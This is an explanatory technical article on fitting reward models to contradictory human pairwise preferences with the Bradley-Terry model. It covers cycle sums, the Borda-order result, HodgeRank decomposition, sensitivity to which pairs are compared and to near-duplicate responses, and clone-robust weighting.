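# Turning Contradictory Human Preference Judgements into a Single Utility Function for AI Alignment

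## Utility functions, pairwise comparisons and the Bradley-Terry model

AI alignment is the work of making AI systems act in line with what people intend and value. Much of it relies on pairwise comparisons, in which developers show a person two outputs of a system and ask which is better. Developers collect many such answers and fit a utility function to them, which assigns a number to each option, with higher numbers for more preferred options. They then train the system to produce outputs with high numbers.

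People's answers contradict one another. They reverse their own judgements, disagree with each other, and sometimes choose in a circle, preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. No numbers can reproduce that circle, because A's number would have to be higher than B's, B's higher than C's, and C's higher than A's. The usual method still assigns numbers. Researchers disagree about how to interpret the contradictions. They may be errors around a real utility, the result of several consistent preferences mixed together, preferences that really are circular, or a sign that the person has not yet settled what to want. Which explanation is right affects what a system trained on the numbers ought to do.

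### From comparisons to a trained system

A pairwise comparison records which of two options someone judges better, but not by how much. Developers ask for comparisons because people find scoring hard. Rawat (2026) observes in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* that an evaluator cannot put a meaningful number on a paragraph of text but can reliably tell which of two responses is better. A large part of the dispute is about how reliable these judgements are.

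*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) brought the approach to deep learning. Christiano and colleagues trained simulated robots and Atari-playing agents without giving them the tasks' own scores. Contractors watched pairs of clips of the agents, each one or two seconds long, and marked which clip they preferred, that the two were equally good, or that they could not compare them. Each answer took three to five seconds on average, and the experiments needed between thirty minutes and five hours of human time. Reinforcement learning, in which a system tries actions and shifts towards those that earn reward, needs hundreds or thousands of hours of experience, far too much for a person to judge live. Christiano and colleagues therefore had people judge less than 1% of what the agents did, fitted a reward function to those judgements, and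 trained the agents on its output.

Language models go through three steps, which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, set out. Developers first fine-tune a pretrained model on examples of good answers. Next they sample pairs of responses to the same prompt and have annotators, the people who give comparisons for training, pick the better of each pair. To these choices they fit a reward model, a learned utility function that scores responses; often it is the language model itself with one extra layer that outputs a single number. Last, they adjust the policy, which is the system's rule for choosing responses, given as probabilities. The adjustment maximises

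$$\mathbb{E}\,[r(x,y)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}),$$

where $r(x,y)$ is the score of response $y$ to prompt $x$, $\pi$ is the policy, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the model from the first step, and the KL term measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from that starting point. The number $\beta$ sets the price of moving. Rafailov and colleagues' own method, direct preference optimization, fits the same preference formula straight to the policy's probabilities, with no separate reward model.

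Either way, the annotators' judgements affect the policy only through a single score for each response, so any information in the comparisons that these scores cannot represent is lost.

### What a utility function requires

A utility function can represent a person's preferences only if they are complete and transitive. Completeness means that, for any two options, the person prefers one or is indifferent. Transitivity means that if the person prefers A to B and B to C, they also prefer A to C, and the same holds for indifference. Both conditions are necessary because any two numbers can be compared and their order is transitive. For a finite list of options, they are also sufficient, because we can sort the options from worst to best and number them in order, giving ties the same number.

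Training data rarely tests completeness. In their experiments, Christiano and colleagues recorded a tie as half a vote for each clip but excluded pairs that the contractor called incomparable from the database. The fitted reward still ranked those pairs.

Sorting and numbering gives an ordinal utility, in which only the order means anything: 1, 2, 3 and 1, 2, 100 describe the same person. A cardinal utility also gives meaning to the gaps, so that the step from 2 to 100 stands for a far bigger improvement than the step from 1 to 2. Does a reward model need the gaps? Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, argue that it does not, since any transformation that keeps the order also keeps the best response on top. That is right for a developer who samples several responses and keeps the highest scorer. It fails for the policy objective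 above, whose exact solution is

$$\pi(y\mid x) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\, \exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big).$$

If $\beta = 0.1$ and two responses' scores differ by 0.5, the solution multiplies the odds of the higher-scoring response against the other by $e^{5}$, or about 148. Doubling all the scores preserves their order but raises this factor to about 22,000. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that, under strong optimisation, a seemingly minor flaw in the scores can shift a great deal of probability.

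Developers need cardinal utilities but have only ordinal answers, so they estimate the gaps between utilities from how inconsistent the answers are. If 95 of 100 answers favour A over B, and only 55 of 100 favour C over D, the usual model puts a wide gap between A and B and a narrow one between C and D. If annotators never wavered or disagreed, their answers would give the order of the options but not the size of the gaps.

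### The Bradley-Terry formula

A random utility model makes this precise. Each option has a fixed utility plus random noise, and the person chooses the option with the higher total. Write $r_A$ and $r_B$ for the fixed parts and $\varepsilon_A$ and $\varepsilon_B$ for the noise. The person chooses A when

$$r_A + \varepsilon_A > r_B + \varepsilon_B, \quad\text{that is, when}\quad \varepsilon_B - \varepsilon_A < r_A - r_B.$$

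The probability of that event depends on the shape of the noise. The Bradley-Terry model follows from independent draws from the Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve that statisticians use for the largest of many random quantities. Its cumulative probability is $F(t) = \exp(-e^{-t})$. Let $d = r_A - r_B$. If $\varepsilon_A$ takes the value $t$, then B loses with probability $F(t+d)$. Averaging over $t$ with the Gumbel density $e^{-t}\exp(-e^{-t})$, and substituting $u = e^{-t}$, gives

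$$\int_{-\infty}^{\infty} \exp\!\big(-e^{-(t+d)}\big)\, e^{-t}\exp\!\big(-e^{-t}\big)\,dt = \int_0^\infty \exp\!\big(-u(1+e^{-d})\big)\,du = \frac{1}{1+e^{-d}}.$$

The result is the logistic function, usually written $\sigma(d)$. In other words, the difference between two Gumbel draws follows a logistic distribution, and

$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \sigma(r_A - r_B).$$

In the Bradley-Terry model, the log-odds of choosing A over B equal A's score minus B's score. If A's score is 1 higher than B's, the probability of choosing A is $\sigma(1) \approx 0.73$.

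The noise in the formula can represent disagreement among annotators who each judge consistently, or inconsistency in a single annotator's judgements. Sun and colleagues assume that each response has one fixed utility and that each annotator adds a personal bias, then chooses deterministically, so the only randomness is in which annotator is selected. They note that other assumptions yield the same model, for instance that the act of judging is itself random. Researchers who attribute the noise to a person's own mistakes call the assumption Boltzmann rationality.

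The Bradley-Terry model and its extensions came from several fields. The psychologist Louis Thurstone introduced the noisy comparison in 1927, using Gaussian noise. His model and Bradley-Terry usually give very similar fitted results, according to *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023). The mathematician Ernst Zermelo wrote down the Bradley-Terry formula in 1928 to rate chess players, and Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry independently rediscovered it in 1952. Duncan Luce derived it in 1959 from an axiom that the odds between two options stay the same whatever other options are available. Thurstone's model gives the same probabilities as Luce's if the noise is Gumbel instead of Gaussian (*Parameter Estimation for Thurstone Choice Models*, 2017). The economist Daniel McFadden made the idea usable in empirical work by letting choice probabilities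 depend on measurable attributes of the options, such as their cost. He recalled in Access Magazine that he drew on Thurstone, Marschak and Luce. The Nobel Prize website's page *Daniel L. McFadden* dates this work to the 1970s and gives forecasting public transport use as an example. A reward model follows McFadden's approach but uses a neural network in place of the list of attributes.

Developers fit the scores by maximum likelihood: they look for the scores under which the recorded choices would have been most probable. If $y_w$ is the response that an annotator preferred and $y_l$ the one the annotator rejected, the quantity to minimise is

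$$\mathcal{L}(r) = -\sum_{(x,\,y_w,\,y_l)} \log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big).$$

A comparison adds 0.31 to the loss when the preferred response scores one point higher and 1.31 when it scores one point lower. For a single pair, the best-fitting gap in scores is the log-odds of the observed choices, so 73 votes against 27 give $\log(73/27) \approx 0.99$. If all 100 annotators choose the same response, the loss keeps falling as the gap widens, so no finite gap fits best. Christiano and colleagues changed the formula to assume a 10% chance that the person answered at random, reasoning that people make mistakes at some constant rate however obvious the answer. This caps every predicted probability at 95%.

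The loss depends only on differences between the scores of responses to the same prompt, so the scores have no natural zero. Adding 5 to the score of every response to one prompt doesn't change the predictions, and Rafailov and colleagues show that it doesn't change the optimal policy either. If a response to one prompt scores 4 and a response to another scores 2, that is therefore no evidence that the first response is better.

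### Five things called inconsistency

People use the word for at least five situations, and the Bradley-Terry model copes with some far better than with others.

An annotator may prefer the shorter of two summaries on Monday and the longer one on Thursday. The Bradley-Terry model allows for such reversals because it gives each choice a probability strictly between 0 and 1. If the annotator picks the shorter summary seven times in ten, the model reproduces that rate when the shorter summary's utility is 0.85 higher than the longer one's.

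The Bradley-Terry model can match the proportion of annotators who prefer each answer, but it can't distinguish consistent disagreement from indifference. If half of the annotators always prefer a blunt answer and half always prefer a gentle one, the model gives the two answers equal utility, as it would if no one had a preference. Halpern and colleagues describe standard training as treating annotators as interchangeable and their conflicts as noisy observations of a common truth. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) proposes giving each response a distribution of scores, partly because a distribution can have two peaks when annotators disagree.

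One person's preferences can also form a cycle. Suppose someone choosing between two flats takes the cheaper one if they are close in size and the larger one otherwise. The flats measure 40, 45 and 50 square metres, and the larger the flat, the more expensive it is. This person takes the 40 over the 45, the 45 over the 50, and the 50 over the 40. In *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, Raheja and Pochhi (2026) give the same explanation for human cycles, that different attributes dominate different comparisons.

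The model can represent such a cycle if it arises occasionally from noise, but not if the person repeats it consistently. If A, B and C have scores of 2, 1 and 0, and a person compares each pair once with independent noise, the person will choose A over B, B over C and C over A about 6.4% of the time. They will make the three opposite choices equally often, because the Bradley-Terry formula, as Hamilton and colleagues show, is equivalent to a rule that every cycle of three is exactly as probable as its reverse. The flat-hunter's choices form a cycle in the same direction every time, so no set of scores fits them.

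A group's preferences can form a cycle even when no member's preferences do. Suppose three colleagues rank three places for lunch. Ana's order is Thai, Italian, Greek; Ben's is Italian, Greek, Thai; and Chloe's is Greek, Thai, Italian. Two of the three prefer Thai to Italian, two prefer Italian to Greek, and two prefer Greek to Thai. This is called a Condorcet cycle. If a new random draw decides which colleague judges each pair, the answers form this cycle with probability 8/27 and the reverse cycle with probability 1/27. The Bradley-Terry model requires these probabilities to be equal, so no scores fit the group exactly, although a utility function can represent each colleague's preferences. The fitting procedure still returns scores. In the idealised case that Halpern and colleagues analyse, those scores rank options by Borda score, which is the average probability that an option beats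 the options in the comparison pool.

A choice can also change with the framing of the question or the criterion. An annotator comparing two replies to a medical question might pick the detailed one when asked which is more helpful, but the one that recommends seeing a doctor when asked which is safer. A single score per response cannot represent both choices, and they appear as a split vote when the data are pooled. If the developer has recorded which question the annotator was asked, adding it to the prompt and letting the score depend on it removes the contradiction.

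Most training sets record only a prompt, two responses and a choice, so a reversal, a disagreement and a change of criterion all appear as some votes for one response and some for the other. Cycles usually do not appear at all, because finding one requires comparing all three pairs among the same three responses, and reward-model data seldom include all three comparisons. Sun and colleagues contrast these data with a public arena for ranking chatbots, where more than 1.7 million comparisons covered 130 models. In reward modelling, each response is typically compared with only one other, once. Some developers have annotators rank several responses together and then split the ranking into pairs. Pairs from one person's ranking can never form a cycle, even if that person's choices would have formed one had they compared the responses two at a time.

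## What the fitted score does with contradictory judgements

Suppose annotators compare three responses to the same prompt, A, B and C. From best to worst, 40% of them rank the responses A, B, C, 40% rank them C, A, B, and 20% rank them B, C, A. Every annotator is consistent, yet the pooled answers form a Condorcet cycle. A beats B with 80% of the votes, B beats C with 60%, and C beats A with 60%.

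The same percentages could come from a single annotator who ranks by a different criterion on different days. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a judgement but is missing from the data, including differences between annotators, changes of criterion and plain error. The Bradley-Terry fit uses only the percentages, so the results below hold whichever of these produced the percentages.

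### The cycle sum

If some set of scores reproduced the percentages exactly, the log-odds for each pair would equal the difference between two scores. Around the loop, those differences cancel:

$$(r_A-r_B)+(r_B-r_C)+(r_C-r_A)=0.$$

The annotators' log-odds do not:

$$\log\frac{0.8}{0.2}+\log\frac{0.6}{0.4}+\log\frac{0.6}{0.4}=\log(4\times 1.5\times 1.5)=\log 9\approx 2.20.$$

*The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) calls this total the cycle sum. If it is not zero, no set of scores fits. If annotators have compared every pair and every loop of three sums to zero, a developer can find scores that fit by setting one response's score to 0 and giving each other response a score equal to its log-odds against that one.

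Jiang, Lim and colleagues (2008), in *Statistical ranking and combinatorial Hodge theory*, compare the condition to exchange rates. Changing pounds into euros, euros into yen and yen back into pounds should return the original amount. If the three rates multiply to anything but 1, a trader can profit by trading around the loop. The odds for A, B and C multiply to 9 rather than 1.

A cycle sum can differ from zero even when the majorities don't form a cycle. Suppose 80% of annotators rank three responses in the order A, B, C and the other 20% rank them in reverse. Then A beats B, B beats C and A beats C, each with 80% of the judgements. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, odds of 4 to 1 on the first two pairs would require odds of 16 to 1 on the third, or 94%. The formula therefore fails here too, with a cycle sum of $\log 4 \approx 1.39$, although in this case the fitted scores still follow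 the majority's order.

Dong et al. give an example in which each response beats the next with two-thirds of the votes, so the cycle sum is $3\log 2 \approx 2.08$. The votes split the same way among the three colleagues choosing between Thai, Italian and Greek food. Each option wins one comparison and loses one by the same margin, so the best fit gives all three equal scores.

### The scores that come out

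The fitting procedure returns finite scores only if, however the responses are divided into two groups, some response in each group has beaten one in the other at least once. Hamilton and colleagues attribute this condition to the mathematician Lester Ford. Cycles help to meet it. If every annotator prefers A to B, B to C and A to C, widening the gaps between the scores always improves the fit, so no finite scores fit best. If every annotator instead prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, the best fit gives all three responses the same score.

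In the 40-40-20 example each pair has votes on both sides, so a finite fit exists. Suppose there are 100 comparisons of each pair. A wins 80 against B and 40 against C, for a total of 120. C wins 100 in total and B wins 80. Zermelo's original method finds the fit by repetition. Write $\pi_i = e^{r_i}$ for the strength of response $i$, $w_i$ for its total wins and $m_{ij}$ for the number of comparisons between $i$ and $j$. Each round replaces every strength with

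$$\pi_i \leftarrow \frac{w_i}{\sum_{j\neq i} m_{ij}/(\pi_i+\pi_j)}.$$

If all three strengths start at 1, the first round changes them to 1.2 for A, 1 for C and 0.8 for B. Later rounds widen the gaps a little, and with C held at 1, the strengths settle at about 1.31 for A and 0.76 for B. The procedure reaches the same answer from any starting point under Ford's condition, according to *Convergence analysis of a family of Zermelo-type iterations for the Bradley–Terry model* (2026). Taking logarithms of the final strengths gives scores of about 0.27 for A, 0 for C and −0.27 for B.

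| Pair | Observed | Fitted |
|---|---|---|
| A over B | 80% | 63% |
| B over C | 60% | 43% |
| C over A | 60% | 43% |

Most annotators prefer B to C and most prefer C to A, but the fitted model predicts the opposite in both cases. It keeps only the largest majority, A over B, and predicts a smaller one than the annotators gave. The model underestimates all three majorities in the loop by the same amount, just under 17 percentage points.

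Predicting 50% for every pair gives an average loss of 0.693 per comparison. Predicting the true percentages gives 0.615, the lowest possible loss. The fitted scores give 0.675, so they achieve less than a quarter of the possible improvement. Dong and colleagues prove a lower bound on this kind of shortfall. The bound is proportional to the average squared cycle sum, discounted for triples that contain a lopsided pair. It applies to any scores whose predictions are no more extreme than the vote split on any pair. In the example, the bound is about a quarter of the actual shortfall, so it is loose.

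Training can turn these small gaps into large differences in behaviour. If the starting model gives the three responses equal probability and $\beta = 0.1$, the optimal policy produces A 93% of the time, C 6% and B less than 1%. Yet 60% of the annotators prefer C to A. A maximal lottery, a random choice that no other choice beats on average, would pick C 60% of the time.

### Why the scores follow the Borda order

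A's Borda score is $(0.8+0.4)/2 = 0.6$, C's is $(0.6+0.4)/2 = 0.5$ and B's is $(0.2+0.6)/2 = 0.4$. The fitted scores rank the responses in the same order, as they always do when each response can take any score.

The proof needs only the condition that the loss is flat at its minimum. Let $P(y,z)$ be the proportion of annotators who prefer $y$ to $z$. Suppose the developer forms pairs by drawing two responses independently, with response $y$ coming up with probability $D(y)$, and treat a response drawn against itself as a tie, so that $P(y,y)=\tfrac12$. With unlimited data the loss is

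$$\mathcal{L}(r) = -\sum_{y,z} D(y)\,D(z)\,P(y,z)\,\log\sigma\big(r(y)-r(z)\big).$$

Take one pair and write $d$ for the gap $r(y)-r(z)$ and $P$ for $P(y,z)$. Apart from its weight, the pair contributes $-P\log\sigma(d)-(1-P)\log\sigma(-d)$ to the loss. The slope of this expression in $d$ is $\sigma(d)-P$, the predicted probability minus the observed one. Adding up all the pairs that involve $y$ gives

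$$\frac{\partial\mathcal{L}}{\partial r(y)} = D(y)\sum_z D(z)\Big[\sigma\big(r(y)-r(z)\big)-P(y,z)\Big].$$

At the minimum this is zero for every $y$, so

$$\sum_z D(z)\,P(y,z) \;=\; \sum_z D(z)\,\sigma\big(r(y)-r(z)\big).$$

The left side is the Borda score of $y$, and the right side is the Borda score that the fitted model predicts for $y$. Define $f(t)=\sum_z D(z)\,\sigma(t-r(z))$. This function is the same for every response, and it increases with $t$ because each of its terms does. The right side is $f(r(y))$, so one response has a higher Borda score than another exactly when it has a higher fitted score.

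Counting self-comparisons as ties changes the example's Borda scores to 0.57, 0.5 and 0.43 but keeps their order. Adding the usual penalty on large scores, $\frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_y r(y)^2$, which guarantees that a finite fit exists, doesn't change the order either. *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang, 2025) shows that, with equal sampling, the penalty only adds a multiple of $r(y)$ to the right side, which still rises with $r(y)$.

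The proof also shows that once the developer has fixed how often each pair is compared, the scores depend only on each response's total wins, so the fit discards which responses it beat. Suppose one vote for A over B, one for B over C and one for C over A are all reversed. Each response loses one win and gains another, so the totals and the scores stay the same. Reversing 20 such sets of three in the example leaves A ahead of B, A ahead of C and C ahead of B, each by 60 to 40. A population in which 60% rank the responses A, C, B and 40% rank them B, C, A would produce exactly these votes. That population has no majority cycle, unlike the one in the example, but both get scores of 0.27 for A, 0 for C and −0.27 for B.

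The result is much older than language models. Halpern and colleagues trace the equation that sets actual wins equal to predicted wins to Zermelo's chess paper. Bradley and Terry rediscovered it, as did Ford later (1957). Henry Daniels (1969) and Thomas Jech (1983) restated it. All of them assumed that the Bradley-Terry model had generated the results, so they didn't examine what the fit does when the model is wrong. Halpern and colleagues credit *Relationships between Borda voting and Zermelo ranking*, by Anderson, Dandurova and colleagues (2009), with the version closest to the theorem above. Rajkumar and Agarwal published related results in 2014. Siththaranjan and colleagues then proved the theorem for data with hidden context and applied it to the training of AI systems.

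The theorem doesn't cover two features of real training. A neural network's scores can't be set independently, because the same parameters produce all of them, and under that restriction the fit can reverse a preference that every annotator shares. Many developers also reduce the votes on each pair to a single majority label before fitting. Halpern and colleagues point out that this replaces Borda's rule with Copeland's, which ranks responses by how many majority contests they win. In the example, each response wins one contest, so all three would get the same score.

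### Separating the scores from the circulation

Jiang and colleagues developed HodgeRank, a method for measuring how much of a set of comparisons a ranking can express. It treats responses as points and each pair's log-odds as a flow along the edge between them. Any such flow splits in exactly one way into a part that comes from differences between the responses' scores and a part that only circulates, with as much flowing into each response as out of it.

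For three responses compared equally often, the observed log-odds split into a score part that adds up to zero around the loop and a circulating part that is the same on every edge. The circulating part on each edge is therefore a third of the cycle sum, $2.197/3 \approx 0.732$. Subtracting it from the observed log-odds leaves differences that scores can match.

| Edge | Observed log-odds | Score part | Circulating part |
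|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 1.386 | 0.654 | 0.732 |
| B over C | 0.405 | −0.327 | 0.732 |
| C over A | 0.405 | −0.327 | 0.732 |

The scores that produce the middle column are 0.327 for A, 0 for C and −0.327 for B. They are the least-squares fit to the log-odds, and the circulating part is the residual. The fitted and circulating parts are orthogonal, meaning that their edge-by-edge products add up to zero, so their sums of squares add up to that of the log-odds. The circulating part makes up about 71% of this total, so scores can't represent most of what these annotators expressed about A, B and C.

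The least-squares scores differ slightly from the Bradley-Terry scores because they minimise errors in log-odds instead of maximising the likelihood of the votes. The likelihood fit makes a similar split in percentages, so all its errors were 17 points. The two methods agree on the order here, but they don't always. Suppose X beats Y with 99% of the votes, while Z beats both X and Y with 70%. Z has the higher Borda score, 0.70 to 0.645, so Bradley-Terry puts Z first. Least squares puts X first, because a 99% win is a much larger margin than a 70% win on the log-odds scale.

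Jiang and colleagues argue that a ranking should come with a "certificate of reliability", for which they use the size of the part left over after the ranking is fitted. When this remainder is small, the ranking accounts for most of the data, but when it is large, no ranking is a fair summary. They add that a large remainder is not necessarily caused by noise.

With more than three responses, the remainder also shows where the contradictions are. Some are in loops of three. If those dominate, the order of closely ranked responses is unreliable, but the order of responses far apart can still be trusted. Jiang and colleagues imagine gourmets who can't agree on how to rank hamburgers, hot dogs and pizza, or caviar, foie gras and truffles, but who nearly all prefer the second group to the first. Other contradictions appear only in longer loops, which can happen only if annotators have left some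 pairs uncompared. In another of the paper's examples, every loop of three is consistent but a loop of six is not.

The certificate is of little use for typical reward-model data. If each response is compared with only one other, the comparisons contain no loops, so the remainder is zero whatever the annotators think. In that case, a zero remainder is not evidence that their preferences are consistent.

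### The order depends on which pairs annotators compare

If the developer in our example collects votes on only two of the three pairs, the loop disappears and the scores fit the remaining percentages exactly.

| Pairs compared | Scores | Order |
|---|---|---|
| A–B and B–C | A 1.39, B 0, C −0.41 | A, B, C |
| B–C and C–A | B 0.41, C 0, A −0.41 | B, C, A |
| C–A and A–B | C 0.41, A 0, B −1.39 | C, A, B |

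Any of the three responses can come first, depending on which comparison is missing. Each order matches the ranking of one group of annotators, and the second order is the 20% minority's. A developer with only one of these datasets would see a perfect fit and no sign of a problem.

The choice of pairs has this effect only because the votes contradict the model. If the cycle sum were zero, some set of scores would match every pair exactly. Those scores would satisfy the first-order condition whatever the sampling probabilities $D$ were, so with enough data every connected set of comparisons would lead to the same scores.

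Copies of a response have a similar effect. Suppose the developer samples responses from a language model and C turns up four times in slightly different words. Annotators split evenly between any two versions of C and otherwise vote as before. With equal numbers of comparisons for each pair, the Borda scores are now 0.52 for B, 0.50 for every version of C, and 0.48 for A. The order has reversed from A, C, B to B, C, A without any change in the annotators' preferences.

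| Pool | A | B | C | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.50 | A, C, B |
| three extra copies of A | 0.54 | 0.28 | 0.56 | C, A, B |
| three extra copies of B | 0.72 | 0.46 | 0.44 | A, B, C |
| three extra copies of C | 0.48 | 0.52 | 0.50 | B, C, A |

The fitted scores in the last case are about 0.07 for B, 0 for C and −0.07 for A. They predict that 47% of annotators prefer A to B, but 80% do. The fitted ranking agrees with the two smaller majorities and contradicts the largest, which is the reverse of the result with three distinct responses.

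To see why, consider how Borda's rule weighs a single annotator. Someone who puts A directly above B gives A one more win than B. Someone who puts B first, then C, then A gives B two more wins than A, because B also beats C and A also loses to it. In the example, the 80% who prefer A to B all put A directly above B, while the 20% who prefer B to A all put C in between. With $k$ versions of C in the pool, A's lead over B is therefore proportional to

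$$0.8\times 1-0.2\times(k+1)=0.6-0.2k.$$

A leads with one or two versions of C, all three responses tie with three versions, and B leads with four.

*Leaderboard Hacking* (Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) gives evidence that this happens with real votes. It uses more than 100,000 votes from LMArena, a website where people choose between the answers of two unnamed chatbots and a Bradley-Terry fit turns the votes into a league table. For each of 55 chatbots, the researchers looked for a second chatbot that would help the first most if up to ten copies of the second were added to the table. The best helper loses to the chatbot it is helping but beats that chatbot's rivals, which is how C helps B against A. Adding the copies raised most chatbots by one to seven places, and raised one from 19th to 4th.

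The experiment simulated the copies and assumed their results would be identical to the original's. Some of the movement may also come from having too few votes per pair. The 100,000 votes, spread over 1,485 possible pairs, average fewer than 70 per pair, so if a chatbot was lucky against one opponent, copying that opponent would multiply the luck by ten. Even so, the experiment shows that rankings built from a large set of real votes can depend heavily on which other chatbots are included.

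### When dependence on other options is reasonable

The economist Kenneth Arrow proposed that a group's ranking of two options should depend only on how its members rank those two. The Borda count violates this condition because votes involving a third option can affect which of the two comes out ahead. In *Borda's Rule and Arrow's Independence Condition*, Maskin argues that Arrow's condition is too strict because it prevents a rule from taking account of how strongly people feel. He proposes a weaker version and shows that the Borda count is the only rule that satisfies it together with several standard conditions.

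On this view, the minority's extra weight in the example may be justified. If C is a distinct response, an annotator who ranks it between B and A might well see a bigger difference between B and A than one who ranks them next to each other. But three rewordings of C add no information about how strongly anyone prefers B to A, so counting C four times isn't justified. Maskin's argument therefore supports the Borda order for a well-chosen set of responses, but gives no reason to trust that order for whatever set a language model produces.

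Those sets are rarely balanced. Halpern and colleagues note that a language model's samples tend to cluster around a few answers, with variations in wording, order and length. Near-duplicates are harder to remove than exact duplicates, which are easy to filter out, and how many versions of each answer remain depends on the sampling and filtering as much as on anyone's preferences.

### Weighting the comparisons to allow for near copies

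Procaccia and colleagues turn this concern into a formal requirement. If a developer adds a response that is close enough to an existing one, the two should get nearly the same score and all the other scores should barely move. They prove that the standard fit fails this test, and propose a weighted loss that passes it:

$$-\sum_{y,z} w(y)\,w(z)\,P(y,z)\,\log\sigma\big(r(y)-r(z)\big)+\frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_y w(y)\,r(y)^2.$$

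An embedding model converts each response to a list of numbers, which gives its position in a space. The weight $w(y)$ is the share of that space that lies closer to $y$ than to any other response in the data. In an illustration by Procaccia and colleagues, the space is a square with responses at three corners. The response at the middle corner gets a weight of 0.25 and the other two get 0.375 each. When they add a fourth response very near one of the outer two, the new response gets 0.395 and the weight of the one beside it drops to 0.025. The other two weights change only slightly, from 0.375 to 0.34 and from 0.25 to 0.24.

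Apart from the penalty, this loss has the same form as the one in the Borda proof, with the weights in place of the sampling probabilities. The weighted fit therefore ranks responses by a weighted Borda score, in which a win over a response from a crowded area counts for less. If the four versions of C in our example share the weight of one response, the unpenalised fit returns to 0.27, 0 and −0.27. Procaccia and colleagues describe their method as estimating what the ordinary fit would give if the data covered the whole space of responses evenly.

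Procaccia and colleagues tried the standard and weighted fits on descriptions of Paris written by GPT-4o mini. The same model played three types of annotator, who cared to different degrees about food, art and romance. On the original dataset, the standard fit gave romantic descriptions the highest average score. After the researchers added near copies, it gave descriptions about art the highest average score. The weighted fit's averages stayed roughly the same. The researchers built this case to show that the problem can occur, and they say it does not show how often the problem occurs.

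The weighted fit does not remove the contradiction between A, B and C, and it still reverses two of the three majorities. Someone also has to choose the weights, which the sampling process previously set by accident. Halpern and colleagues point out that the guarantee depends on the embedding, the measure of distance and which responses count as the whole space. These choices can decide the winner. If C's region takes up more than 60% of the space and A and B split the rest equally, the weighted fit puts B first, as the extra copies did.

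The guarantee also assumes that annotators' opinions change smoothly across the map. An embedding might put "take this with food" very close to "do not take this with food", even though annotators would not regard them as copies. The proof also requires many comparisons of every pair, but in practice each response usually appears in only one comparison. Procaccia and colleagues suggest grouping similar responses and comparing the groups. This would give each group more votes, but the developer would again have to decide which responses count as the same.

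## The view that contradictions are errors around a real utility

A person who reverses a judgement may have misread one of the responses or been tired on one of the two occasions. Someone who explains every contradiction this way believes that each response has a real utility, which people perceive imprecisely. On this view, reversals, cycles and disagreements are like the scatter in repeated thermometer readings, and a developer should average them out.

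### How averaging recovers a real gap

Suppose a person's utility for A is 1 higher than for B, and their errors follow the Bradley-Terry formula. They pick A 73% of the time and wrongly pick B the other 27%. If they answer eleven times and their errors are independent, there is a 95% chance that most of their answers favour A. The chance is the same if eleven people who share the same utility each answer once.

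The estimate of the gap, which is the log-odds of the votes, also becomes more precise. Its standard error is about $1/\sqrt{n\,p\,(1-p)}$, where $n$ is the number of votes and $p$ is the probability of choosing A.

| Votes | Range containing 95% of estimates, if the true gap is 1 |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0.56 to 1.44 |
| 1,000 | 0.86 to 1.14 |
| 10,000 | 0.96 to 1.04 |

Errors of judgement should also be more common between close options. With a gap of 0.2, the person picks the better response only 55% of the time, and it takes about 270 votes for the majority to be right 95% of the time. Careless clicking, by contrast, would produce as many mistakes on easy pairs as on hard ones.

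Whether independent error can explain a cycle depends on the number of votes. Suppose all the voters in the running example share one utility. With ten votes on each pair, A would beat B by 8–2, B would beat C by 6–4 and C would beat A by 6–4. By a standard likelihood-ratio test, votes would fit a single set of scores this badly about 6% of the time, so chance could explain the cycle. With a hundred votes on each pair and the same percentages, the probability falls to a few in a billion.

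Averaging doesn't remove errors that the voters share. If everyone overrates longer responses by 0.5, the estimated utility gap between a longer response and a shorter one will converge on a value that is off by 0.5. Collecting more votes will make the estimate more precise but won't correct the error.

Typical reward-model data contain far too few comparisons to estimate each response's score separately, which according to Sun and colleagues would take at least on the order of $N\log N$ comparisons for $N$ responses. A reward model needs fewer because it calculates scores from features of the text, much as a sports analyst predicts how a new team will do from its players and funding. Sound judgements about similar responses can then offset a mistake about one of them, and the model can score responses that nobody has judged.

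Sun and colleagues prove that the predicted choice probabilities converge on the true ones as comparisons accumulate, provided the true utility is a smooth enough function of the features and training comes close to the best possible fit. The guarantee weakens quickly as features are added, because the main term of the error bound shrinks like $n^{-s/(s+d)}$, where $n$ is the number of comparisons, $s$ measures smoothness and $d$ is the number of features. If $s=2$ and $d=1{,}000$, ten times as much data lowers that term by less than 1%. The proof also assumes that a true utility exists, so it isn't evidence that one does.

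### Repeat judgements of AI responses

If contradictions are errors around a real utility, people who see the same two responses twice should sometimes switch their preference, and should do so more often when the responses are close in utility. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) provides a small test. Participants recruited online compared answers to questions from their own ChatGPT histories. The same AI model wrote both answers in each pair, one with access to facts about the participant and one without. Participants could rate either answer as much better or slightly better, or rate the two as about the same.

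Ten participants came back three days later and judged 75 of the same pairs again, without seeing their earlier choices. All 75 original answers had favoured one side.

| Original answer | Same side preferred again | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Much better | 34 of 46 | 73.9% | 60–84% |
| Slightly better | 17 of 29 | 58.6% | 41–74% |
| All | 51 of 75 | 68.0% | 57–77% |

People often contradict themselves. The difference between strong and slight preferences is in the direction the error view predicts, but a difference at least this large would arise about one time in six if strength had no effect. The intervals are too narrow because they treat the 75 comparisons as independent, even though they came from only ten people.

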